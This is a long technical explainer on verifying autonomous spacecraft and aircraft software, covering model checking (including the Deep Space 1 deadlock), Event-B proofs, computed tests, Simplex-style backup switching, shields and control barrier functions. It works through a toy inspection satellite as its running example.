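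In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues translated the core of the executive by hand from about 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. The modelling took 12 person-weeks. The group checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task relying on a broken setting stops. The searches typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 20 seconds or less. SPIN found five errors. One violated the lock rule, three violated the rule about broken settings, and one merely made some code run twice.

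One of the serious errors was a brief gap between a background process's check for new events and the moment it went to sleep. If the check found nothing and a setting then broke during this gap, the wake-up signal came too early to have any effect, and the process went to sleep without responding to the problem. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt.

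On 18 May 1999, less than a day after the Remote Agent took control, its executive stopped. Two of its processes were each waiting for a signal from the other, because one had missed a signal in the same kind of gap. The probe was then 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock, because it depended on very precise timing. Programmers had written the faulty code after the 1997 analysis ended, in a part of the executive that the analysis did not cover.

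Another group at NASA's Ames Research Center, including several people who had worked on the 1997 analysis, then tried to find the error knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them. Within a weekend, the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. Some of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the experiment does not show how long an unguided search would have taken.

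This is good evidence that model checking finds timing errors that ordinary tests miss, but weaker evidence that finding no errors in the model would have meant the program had none. Havelund and colleagues simplified the LISP code informally and acknowledge that they may have left errors out of the model, although every error they found in the model was also in the code.

Work with SPIN has continued. *Model checking for formal verification of space systems* describes the integration of SPIN into TASTE, a toolset for developing space software. It also describes plans to inject errors into the models so that engineers can check fault recovery. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) applies SPIN to key modules of ICAROUS, a software architecture for autonomous aircraft.

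### Proving one layer against the next

Engineers can also prove a rule without listing every state. In the corrected toy model, they need one statement that stays true after every move: the inspector is not across the surface, and if it is in safe mode, it has stopped. Safe mode can start only after the inspector has stopped, so that move keeps the statement true. The inspector can drift across only if it is in safe mode and still moving, which the statement rules out. The other three moves don't affect either part, so the proof takes five short checks, one per move, however many states the model has.

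Event-B, a method for developing software together with its proofs, extends this idea to layers. Developers start with a coarse model and add detail in steps, called refinements, proving at each step that the detailed model still has the properties of the coarser one. Troubitsyna (2012), in *Dependability-Explicit Engineering with Event-B*, describes how her group used the method for satellite software and other systems that respond to faults by falling back to more limited modes. The developers proved that mode changes in neighbouring layers were consistent. For the inspector, such a proof might show that the thrusters are always enabled when the vehicle mode is "braking".

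Troubitsyna reports that this proof-based approach scales well, whereas testing and model checking scale poorly for systems with complicated mode changes. This is the developers' own assessment, and her overview gives no timings. The proofs also started from predefined mode logic. Two layers can agree on the wrong response, so the group later added a failure-mode analysis of each mode to identify which mode changes the vehicle needs. It remained an open issue whether a formal model adequately represents the written safety requirements.

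### Computing tests for the finished system

Model checking requires a model, which engineers sometimes lack because a supplier has not provided the code. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that computes tests directly from the requirements, written in a logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The tool treats testing as a game in which the tester tries to expose a fault whatever the system does, assuming the system otherwise meets the requirements.

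One example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. A camera must take a picture if a car on the farm road races off as soon as its light turns green. The requirements do not fix when the light changes, so a fixed list of inputs might miss that moment. The computed test first reports no car until the highway light is green. It then reports a waiting car until the farm-road light turns green, and removes the car at the next step. A correct system must now take a picture, so the test exposes a camera signal permanently stuck at "off".

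The tool distinguishes faults that occur once, repeatedly, from some point onwards, or permanently. It looks for a test that reveals the least frequent kind of fault possible, because that test will also catch the more frequent kinds. The test is guaranteed to catch these faults only if it runs long enough, and the user has to judge how long that is.

Bloem and colleagues tried the method on a safety-critical software component of the German satellite Eu:CROPIS. Adding the computed tests to random ones exercised more of the code and caught more of the small bugs they had planted. The computed tests reached behaviour that needs a complex series of inputs, which random testing is unlikely to produce. The method relies on the common assumption that tests that catch simple bugs, such as the planted ones, also catch more complex bugs.

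### What the methods assume

These methods give strong results for conventional flight software, provided that the following assumptions hold.

1. The software has a finite number of modes. An exhaustive search ends only when it runs out of new states. To model the deadlock on Deep Space 1, the group at Ames made an event counter return to zero after two, because a counter without a limit would have made the number of states explode.

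2. Engineers know which faults can occur. They build failure tables, injection tests and model-checker moves from a list of faults. The toy model contains no thruster failure, so its proof does not cover one.

3. Faults occur one at a time, or in combinations that engineers have chosen to examine. A switch to a spare sensor can pass every single-fault test and still fail in flight because the spare is already broken.

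4. Sensors behave in known ways, even when they fail. The toy model's collision monitor always signals in time. Engineers could add a frozen or noisy sensor, but they would have to specify the pattern of its errors.

5. The software stays the same after verification. A small patch can invalidate an earlier result. The Deep Space 1 team wrote a patch for the deadlock but did not send it to the probe, partly because it had not tested the patch enough.

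6. Delays have known limits. The toy model lets the inspector start braking before it moves any closer. If a busy computer delays the command by ten seconds, the real inspector travels another five metres first.

7. The layers are independent, except for interactions that the model includes. Layers that share a sensor, processor or power supply can fail together. One layer can also change the conditions under which engineers verified another, for example by turning off the thrusters it needs.

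## Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a well-known way to prove a system safe without relying on its unproven controller. They originally designed it to let engineers upgrade a running system's control software without causing an accident if the new version was faulty.

A Simplex system has a main controller that performs well but has not been proved safe, a backup controller, and a decision module. The backup controller may be slow or wasteful, but engineers have proved that it keeps the vehicle safe if it takes over within a known range of situations. In every control period, the decision module sends one controller's command to the actuators. On the inspector, the network is the main controller and full braking is the backup.

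*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites later uses of the pattern in aircraft flight control and spacecraft autonomy. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat* (2016) builds on it to control the attitude of a satellite made up of six 10 cm units. According to Hobbs and colleagues, work on certifying Simplex systems led to the first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

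### The recoverable set

Let A be the set of states that break no safety rule. For the inspector, these are all states whose distance d from the keep-out surface is at least zero. The recoverable set R is a smaller set inside A. If the backup controller takes over while the vehicle is in R, the vehicle stays in R from then on.

The inspector's backup brakes at a = 0.02 m/s² until the inspector stops, then holds it still. With v as the speed towards the target, the recoverable set is

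R = {(d, v): d ≥ 0 and v ≤ √(2ad)}.

At 0.5 m/s, the inspector needs 6.25 metres to stop, so a state 5 metres out is in A but not in R. R also depends on the backup controller. If the backup used only half the thrust, the inspector would need 12.5 metres to stop, and many states would drop out of R.

*RESCUE* (2026) shows the same dependence in robot manipulation. The study examined 66 failed runs of a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Only 14 runs had a saved state that met the study's criterion for recovery if the network simply carried on. With a scripted recovery manoeuvre, 33 runs had such a state. The last one came at a median of step 44 out of 220 when the network carried on, and step 64 with the manoeuvre. Alarms often came after the last recoverable state, too late for the intervention to help.

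### The switching rule

Let x be the current state and F(x, u) the state that the model predicts one control period after command u. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the decision module uses this rule:

- If F(x, u_main) is in R, send u_main.
- Otherwise, send u_backup.

A vehicle that starts in R never breaks a safety rule, because it never leaves R and no state in R breaks one. The module sends the main controller's command only if it has checked that the next state will be in R, and the backup's command never takes the vehicle out of R. So if the vehicle is in R now, it will still be in R one period later, whichever command the module sends. The same argument applies to every later period.

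The proof doesn't depend on any property of the main controller, so it would hold even if the network output random numbers. Such a network would be useless for photographing the target, though, because the backup would keep stopping it.

The proof holds only if the vehicle starts in R, the model F is accurate, the module decides in time, and the backup works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If both controllers run on one computer and its operating system crashes, no backup command reaches the thrusters.

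### Where the inspector must switch

The inspector's decision module acts once a second, so it has to allow for whatever the network might do before the next decision. In the worst case, the network accelerates the inspector towards the target at the full 0.02 m/s². The inspector covers 0.51 metres in that second and reaches 0.52 m/s. Stopping from there takes 0.52²/0.04, or 6.76 metres. The module must therefore switch to the backup if the inspector is closer than 0.51 + 6.76 = 7.27 metres.

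If the distance sensor can also read up to 0.3 metres too long, the module must switch at a reading of 7.57 metres.

For a delay of τ seconds before the backup takes over, the same calculation gives a switching distance of

v²/(2a) + 2vτ + aτ².

At 0.5 m/s, one second of delay adds about a metre to the switching distance if the network accelerates, twice as much as if it holds its speed. Half of this metre is the distance covered during the delay, and almost all the rest is the extra braking distance from the higher speed. A persistence of three readings would raise the switching distance to 9.43 metres before any allowance for range error. The earlier figure of 7.75 metres for three readings was for constant speed, so it would be too short if the network accelerated.

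*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this worst-case method as common. The method shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a period lasts. The module can use a smaller margin if it checks the command that the network has actually output.

| Network's command for the next second | Speed afterwards | Least distance | Least reading with 0.3 m range error |
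|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust towards the target | 0.52 m/s | 7.27 m | 7.57 m |
| No thrust | 0.50 m/s | 6.75 m | 7.05 m |
| Full braking | 0.48 m/s | 6.25 m | 6.55 m |

This check lets a network that brakes in time keep control, but it adds the assumption that the thrusters carry out the command as predicted. Unlike the worst-case rule, the command check does not account for a thruster that sticks open after a "no thrust" command.

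The allowance for range error must be a firm upper bound. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) warns that an estimator's covariance, a statistical measure of its uncertainty, does not provide one. If 0.3 metres were one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, about one reading in six would overstate the distance by more than 0.3 metres. The same paper says the clearance must also cover tracking error, the gap between the intended path and the path the vehicle takes.

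In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) formalise two problems, whether a decision period is short enough and whether the vehicle returns to a lower level of risk within a set time. They show how software can generate proofs of both.

Wide margins cause needless takeovers, so the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system measured how late the recovery manoeuvre could start. Test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from these flights that a takeover is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability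 and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) treats the switching logic as an optimisation problem, in which it must guarantee safety and should otherwise perform as well as possible.

### Finding the recoverable set

For straight-line braking, a single formula gives the boundary of R. Most vehicles move in more complicated ways, and for these engineers can compute R before the mission or check during the mission whether individual states are in R.

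Computing R in advance leaves little work for the onboard computer, but the methods scale poorly and often find a set much smaller than the true one, which makes the decision module switch too early. Alternatively, the module can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check whether it reaches a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. This needs a faster computer, and a longer simulation makes the prediction more sensitive to noise and model errors.

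In orbit, the small safe set must be chosen carefully, because an inspection satellite that stops may drift. Hobbs and colleagues offer an alternative to stopping. At certain combinations of position and velocity, an unpowered satellite moves around its target in a closed ellipse, twice as long along the orbit as it is high. If the whole ellipse lies outside the keep-out surface, the satellite can stay on it without thrust, at least in the standard equations. In one of their simulations, a 50 kg satellite with 0.5 newtons of thrust had to stay at least half a kilometre from its target. Every second, the safety module checked whether a planner could still find a safe path to such an ellipse, and switched to that path if the main controller's command would have ruled it out.

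Another method uses a barrier certificate, a function of the state that proves the backup cannot cross from one region into another. For the inspector moving towards its target, one such function is B = 2ad − v², where a is the deceleration under full braking, d is the distance to the target's surface and v is the speed towards it. Under full braking, 2ad and v² both fall by 2av per second, so B stays constant. At the surface, B equals −v², which is negative if the inspector is still moving towards the target. An inspector that starts full braking with B at zero or above therefore cannot cross the surface.

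The same function gives the switching condition. From a starting speed of 0.5 m/s, one second of worst-case thrust lowers B by 0.0408, so the module must switch if B is below 0.0408. Solving for d gives 7.27 metres again, which is easy to calculate by hand without this method. The method is more useful for systems with many variables. Reachability tools, which compute all the states a system can reach, often need an expert to tune them for such systems, whereas a program that finds a barrier certificate can derive the switching condition automatically.

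The faster a backup controller must recover, the fewer states it can recover from. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) computes backups that must bring the system to safety by a deadline. For an inverted pendulum, deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds gave usable controllers, but with a deadline of one second, the regions the backups could recover from were too small to be useful. If the inspector had to stop within ten seconds, its backup could handle only speeds up to 0.2 m/s, however far away the target was.

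A vehicle can also have several backups, each with its own recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measures how each backup recovers at design time, then uses these measurements to build recoverable sets for the current situation. The extra computation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. A safety proof has to use the slowest case, and the paper calls for a formal timing analysis.

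*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) replaces the formula with a network trained to estimate whether a walking robot can still recover. If the estimate is unfavorable or very uncertain, the monitor switches the robot to a balancing controller. In tests, the monitor predicted every fall and raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the hardest pushes, high-confidence warnings came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. These results are good, but they don't replace the proof, which needs a set R from which the backup always succeeds.

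### A backup that nobody has proved safe

Classical Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, which can be hard to do for vehicles with complicated motion. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) still certifies the recovery mode beforehand, but needs an accurate model only of that mode. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that advance proof.

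In this design, the backup controller produces a plan that begins with the main controller's next command and continues with commands meant to keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the vehicle. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and sends the plan's first command. If the plan fails the check or arrives too late, the module continues with the last plan it stored.

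Suppose the inspector is 6.9 metres from the surface, approaching at 0.5 m/s, and its sensor is accurate. The network commands no thrust, and the backup's plan is to coast for one second and then brake for 25. Braking would begin at 6.4 metres and end 0.15 metres short of the surface, so the module accepts the plan. A second later the network again commands no thrust. Under the new plan, braking would begin at 5.9 metres, which is too late. The module rejects this plan and carries out the rest of the stored one, and the inspector stops in time.

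The safety proof again goes step by step. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. The proof doesn't require either controller to be correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan, and the module always recognises it as safe.

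Black-Box Simplex was tested in simulation on groups of F-16s crossing a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The backup controller used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks on their own let two planes come within 175 feet of each other, while the smallest separation under Black-Box Simplex was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both setups were safe, but the networks on their own sent the planes on much larger detours than necessary and kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5 feet.

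A half-foot margin is enough only if the model is almost perfect. In a separate example with seven simple robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for position and velocity errors by computing all the states the robots might reach, which took about two milliseconds. The aircraft's equations are far more complicated, and the group describes this kind of computation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

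Even plain simulation takes time. Their code ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could look only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision period. Using the stored plan when the check is late keeps the vehicle safe, but it takes control away from the main controller more often.

### Handing control back

In early Simplex designs, the backup kept control permanently once it took over. For the inspector, one bad command would end the photography. The Neural Simplex Architecture instead returns control to the network and retrains it during operation to output fewer unsafe commands. Its test cases include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. Retraining doesn't invalidate the safety proof, but it can make the network worse at its task.

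Hobbs and colleagues call a safety layer latched if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular configuration of the vehicle, or an operator's decision, as with InnoCube's Safety Cage. An unlatched layer returns control as soon as the switching rule permits. The F-16 system latches briefly, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

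Unlatched switching can cause chatter, which is rapid alternation between the two controllers. Suppose the inspector is at rest one metre from the surface, and a faulty network outputs full thrust towards the target every second. The decision module allows for 0.3 metres of range error, although the readings are accurate. It accepts forward thrust for five seconds, then brakes for one. It accepts forward thrust for one more second, then brakes for five. Finally, it accepts another second of forward thrust and brakes for one, which leaves the inspector at rest 0.3 metres from the surface. The inspector has broken no rule, but its thrust has reversed five times in 14 seconds, which uses fuel and wears the valves.

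Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. Suppose the network regains control only when the inspector is half a metre beyond the switching distance. The backup then takes over after the first five seconds and brakes to a stop 0.5 metres from the surface, and the thrust reverses only once. At rest, however, the inspector must be 0.82 metres from the surface to meet the return condition. A backup that only holds position will never get it there, so in practice the layer has latched. For the network to regain control, the backup would have to move the inspector away from the surface.

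A dwell time, which sets the shortest period the backup keeps control, has a similar effect. Both measures leave the safety proof intact because the backup can safely act at any time inside R. A dwell time for the main controller would not leave it intact. If the network had to keep control for at least ten seconds, the decision module would have to allow for ten seconds of worst-case thrust, and the switching distance would grow to 18.25 metres.

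The right dwell time for the backup is harder to determine. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of controllers that meet deadlines, says a theory of recovery still has to settle whether repeated disturbances require a minimum dwell time.

### Giving an adaptive controller time to recover

Latching assumes that the main controller won't correct the problem. An adaptive controller, which estimates faults and adjusts its commands, may need to pass a limit briefly before it recovers. Suppose a wiring fault reverses the inspector's thrusters 100 metres from the target. The network commands braking, but the inspector speeds up, and an adaptive network can detect the reversal from this. A layer that latches as soon as the speed passes a limit would hand control to the backup before the network could recover. The backup would also fire the thrusters the wrong way,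 because its proof assumes working thrusters.

Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this problem with a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller infers actuator faults during flight. The controller recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4 per cent of faults that changed its strength, when the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best conventional adaptive method recovered from 55 per cent of the strength faults. A safety layer that latched the spacecraft into a safe hold could still suppress the learned controller.

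Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline. The safety layer allows for the controller's adaptation and engages if the spacecraft has not recovered by the deadline. With this change, the controller stayed 94.5 per cent autonomous, and the layer still caught cases where the spacecraft did not recover.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to set a limit for the next one. For example, engineers could simulate 99 faults from which the controller recovers and sort the recovery times. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of interrupting a recovery, they set the deadline at the 95th shortest time, say 40 seconds. The next recoverable case then has at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing by the deadline. The method doesn't assume any particular distribution of recovery times, but the new case must come from the same conditions as the 99 earlier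 ones.

This is a weaker guarantee than the one Simplex gives. It holds on average over many cases, so the deadline might nearly always be missed for one type of fault and nearly always met for others. It can also fail for faults unlike those in the sample. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in only 57 to 67 per cent of cases with faults outside the original training range, and four times as much data from within that range made performance worse. Shojaei used a model checker to prove that the safety layer's predictor is sound, but the proof covers a model of the predictor and can't show that future faults will resemble past ones.

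A deadline like the one in the example limits how often the layer interrupts a successful recovery, but not how much damage occurs while the layer waits. Waiting 40 seconds may do no harm if the breach is a pointing error far from any obstacle. At 0.5 m/s, however, the inspector travels 20 metres in that time. If it held that speed from 30 metres away, it would take about 45 seconds to reach the switching distance of 7.57 metres, so it could wait out the deadline. From 25 metres, it would take only about 35 seconds. The decision module therefore has to apply both the deadline and the switching distance, and switch at whichever comes first. If the thrusters were reversed, even that switch would not save the inspector, so engineers would also need a backup that can detect the reversal.

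## Shields and filters that change a controller's actions

A shield changes only the network's unsafe commands, whereas a backup controller takes over completely. In shield synthesis, engineers compute the shield in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the vehicle and its surroundings. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture. Alshiekh and colleagues combined shielding with deep reinforcement learning in 2018.

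### Computing a shield by hand

Engineers start synthesis by writing the safety rule as an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the rule still holds. For "never cross the keep-out surface", the automaton needs only two states, "kept" and "broken", with no way back from "broken". Rules about order need more states, such as ones that count the steps in "hold still for two steps before taking a photograph".

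Suppose engineers model the last 12.5 metres before the surface as four cells of 3.125 metres each, with cell 1 nearest the surface. The inspector moves towards the target at 0, 0.25 or 0.5 m/s. Each step lasts 12.5 seconds, in which full thrust changes the speed by 0.25 m/s. The network can brake, coast or thrust towards the target, and braking at rest holds position. To be cautious, the engineers calculate the distance moved in each step from the higher of its starting and ending speeds, so the inspector moves one cell if that speed is 0.25 m/s and two if it is 0.5 m/s.

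The model must also include what can go wrong in the environment. In this example, the forward thruster may stick open and fire for the whole step whenever the network commands it to coast, but braking always works.

A program now pairs the automaton's states with the model's, which gives 12 combinations of cell and speed in which the rule still holds. It treats the approach as a game in which the network picks a command and the environment then determines whether the thruster sticks. The program searches for the winning region, the set of states from which the inspector can keep following the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

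The program starts with all 12 states and, in rounds, removes those with no safe command. The first round removes three states (cell 1 at 0.25 m/s, and cells 1 and 2 at 0.5 m/s) because even braking from them takes the inspector across the surface. The second round removes cell 3 at 0.5 m/s because braking from there leads to cell 1 at 0.25 m/s, a state already removed. The third round removes nothing, leaving eight states.

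| Cell | At rest | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any command | Brake | Brake |
| 3 | Any command | Brake | Lost |
| 2 | Brake | Brake | Lost |
| 1 | Brake | Lost | Lost |

The shield is this table. It allows a command only if every possible result stays in the winning region. In cell 3 at 0.25 m/s, for example, the shield blocks coasting. Coasting can't break the rule within the next step, but if the thruster sticks, the inspector ends up in cell 1 at 0.5 m/s and can no longer stop in time.

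### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply such a table. A pre-shield gives the network a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the network choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In cell 3 at 0.25 m/s, a pre-shield would offer the network only "brake", whereas a post-shield would change the network's "coast" command to "brake".

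With a pre-shield, the network never picks an action that is unsafe according to the model, even early in training when its choices are nearly random. But a pre-shield works only with training algorithms that accept a list of permitted actions. With a post-shield, the designer must choose which action replaces an unsafe one. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the network rates highest, which interferes least with the network's policy.

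Both kinds need a small program that translates sensor readings into states of the model. For the inspector, this program would round distances down to the near edge of a cell and round speeds up. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard training code, but designers still have to write the model for most tasks.

### Shields that accept some risk

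The inspector's shield prepares for a stuck thruster at every step, even if the thruster sticks only once in a million steps. Engineers may prefer to accept such a small risk. In many tasks they have to accept some risk, because no available action is completely safe.

A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of breaking the rule if the controller takes that action now and the safest actions from then on. TempestPy permits an action if this risk is within a set limit. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. Another design, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is riskier than the safest available action by more than a set factor.

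Both designs check one action at a time, so small risks can add up. Suppose the last manoeuvre of an approach always has a 1 per cent risk of crossing the surface, and the network can take two shortcuts beforehand, each with another 1 per cent risk. The limit for the whole approach is 2 per cent. At each shortcut, the shield calculates a risk of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, because its calculation leaves out any later shortcuts. This is under the limit, so the shield permits both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent. A δ-shield that accepts up to twice the lowest possible risk also permits both. With ten shortcuts, the total risk would be 10.5 per cent.

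Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that δ-shields can fail even a weak test of safety. The test requires only that the actions in a run so far match those of at least one controller that stays within the limit. For every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the δ-shield fails this test in at least one model.

They also prove that if the limit is zero, a classical shield like the inspector's makes every controller safe and never changes the actions of a controller that is already safe. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there are models in which no shield can do both.

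The proof uses a five-state model that can also describe the inspector. Suppose the inspector is equally likely to arrive at the target in sunlight or in shadow. In either case it can take a reckless action, which always leads to a crossing, or a careful one, which never does. The limit on the probability of a crossing is 50 per cent. A controller that is reckless only in sunlight, or only in shadow, stays within the limit, so the shield should leave it alone. A controller that is reckless in both crosses the surface every time. On any one approach the shield observes only sunlight or only shadow, so it can't distinguish these controllers. It has to either let the always reckless controller through or block one that is within the limit.

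A shield could avoid this problem by predicting what the network would do in every other situation, but that would require verifying the network.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for "saturated" shields, which are safe shields that can't permit any more controllers without exceeding the limit. In the story, one such shield permits the reckless action only in sunlight. Saturated shields always exist, but the group has no general algorithm for finding one. Their practical method starts from the classical shield and goes through logged actions one at a time. It permits an action if even the worst controller allowed by the enlarged shield stays within the limit.

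In a simulated drone delivery task, a controller that ignored safety reached a bad state in 24 per cent of runs. With the limit on this risk set at 20 per cent, the classical shield cut the risk to zero but permitted only 21 per cent of actions. A version of the δ-shield permitted every action, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent. The shield built from logs permitted 66 per cent of actions and kept the risk at 20 per cent. This benefit depends on the controller, because when a controller chose actions at random in the same task, the shield built from logs permitted no more actions than the classical one.

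Another version learns during operation, but it can permit new actions only after a run ends. If it updated after every step, it could permit the reckless action in sunlight on sunny approaches and in shadow on dark ones. Each of these shields would be safe on its own, but a controller that always chose the reckless action would never be blocked. All these methods also need a complete model with correct probabilities.

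### Uncertain states and wrong assumptions

The shields described so far also require the vehicle's state as input. Suppose the inspector is at rest and its sensor can't distinguish cell 2 from cell 3. The shield can then permit only commands that are safe in both cells, so the inspector has to hold its position, even though thrusting would be safe in cell 3. The number of sets of possible states grows exponentially with the number of states, and twelve states form 4,095 such sets.

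*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this computing time by dividing the model into parts and computing a shield for each. The vehicle may take an action only if all these shields permit it. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. With 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds. The method requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the model leaves out a transition that can really happen, such as a thruster sticking open during braking on the inspector's grid, the guarantee no longer holds.

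Georgescu and colleagues study how to fix a shield when events contradict its model. They write rules in a form called GR(1), which lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the system must meet if those assumptions hold. A program can compute shields for GR(1) rules in polynomial time, whereas the time for the broader class of rules that includes GR(1) grows doubly exponentially with the rules' length.

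One example is a mine pump. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Their system checks the assumptions at every step. If one fails, the system pauses the controller, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Another program then checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they aren't, the learning program weakens them too, and the system computes a new shield. For the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. In tests where high water and methane occurred together, the networks with fixed shields always failed, while those with the adaptive shield always met the rules.

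These scores measure compliance with the repaired rules, which allow the mine to flood while methane is present. A program made this compromise, though an engineer might have made the same one. In the group's other test, a submarine game in which oxygen ran out faster than assumed, the repair kept the oxygen rule and gave up only some of the destinations. If the inspector's brakes turned out weaker than assumed, engineers would also want the safety rule to take priority, so they would have to stop the program from weakening the rule about the keep-out surface.

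### Control barrier functions

The grid offers only three commands, but many actuators can deliver any thrust within a range. A filter can then change a command by just as much as safety requires. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive on a safe set. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h under command u. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, and is often linear, α(h) = γh for a constant γ. Well inside the safe set, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly, but at the edge h is zero and isn't allowed to fall, so the vehicle can't leave the set.

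For the inspector, the barrier certificate used for backup switching also works here:

h = 2ad − v².

Distance alone would not work as h because it changes at a rate of −v, which the filter cannot affect by adjusting the current thrust.

Let u be the acceleration towards the target, between −0.02 and 0.02 m/s². Since d falls at rate v, and v rises at rate u,

ḣ = −2av − 2vu = −2v(a + u).

Full braking means u = −a, which makes ḣ zero, so the inspector can meet the condition from every state in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues require this of any such filter, because otherwise the system could reach a state where no available command meets the condition.

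In each control period, the filter solves this problem, where u_net is the network's command:

- Minimise (u − u_net)²
- subject to −2v(a + u) + γh ≥ 0 and −a ≤ u ≤ a.

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the network's command. Finding it requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to do so in every control period.

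Suppose the inspector is 8 metres from the surface and approaching it at 0.5 m/s, γ is 0.2 per second, and the network commands no thrust. Then h = 0.04 × 8 − 0.25 = 0.07. The condition becomes −(0.02 + u) + 0.014 ≥ 0, so u can be at most −0.006 m/s². The filter therefore replaces zero thrust with braking at 30 per cent of full strength. If the network also commands sideways thrust, the filter doesn't change it, because that thrust doesn't affect h in this straight-line model.

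| Distance at 0.5 m/s | h | Filter's response to "no thrust" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.15 | No change |
| 8.75 m | 0.10 | No change, but at the limit |
| 8 m | 0.07 | Brakes at 30 per cent |
| 7 m | 0.03 | Brakes at 70 per cent |
| 6.25 m | 0 | Brakes at full strength |

Hobbs and colleagues point out that this smooth response avoids chatter but makes the filter more complex and usually takes more computing power than switching. The constant γ determines how early the filter starts correcting the network. If the network commands no thrust, the filter starts correcting it at 8.75 metres with γ at 0.2, and at 6.75 metres with γ at 1. The backup controller would also take over from that network at 6.75 metres, if the sensor is accurate.

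The condition describes continuous time, but a real filter acts at intervals. If the inspector is at rest at the surface, v and ḣ are both zero, whatever the command. The filter would therefore permit full forward thrust, and one second later the inspector would be a centimetre past the surface. To prevent this, engineers can apply the condition to the predicted state at the end of each period. With a period of one second, the new h must be at least (1 − γ) times the old one.

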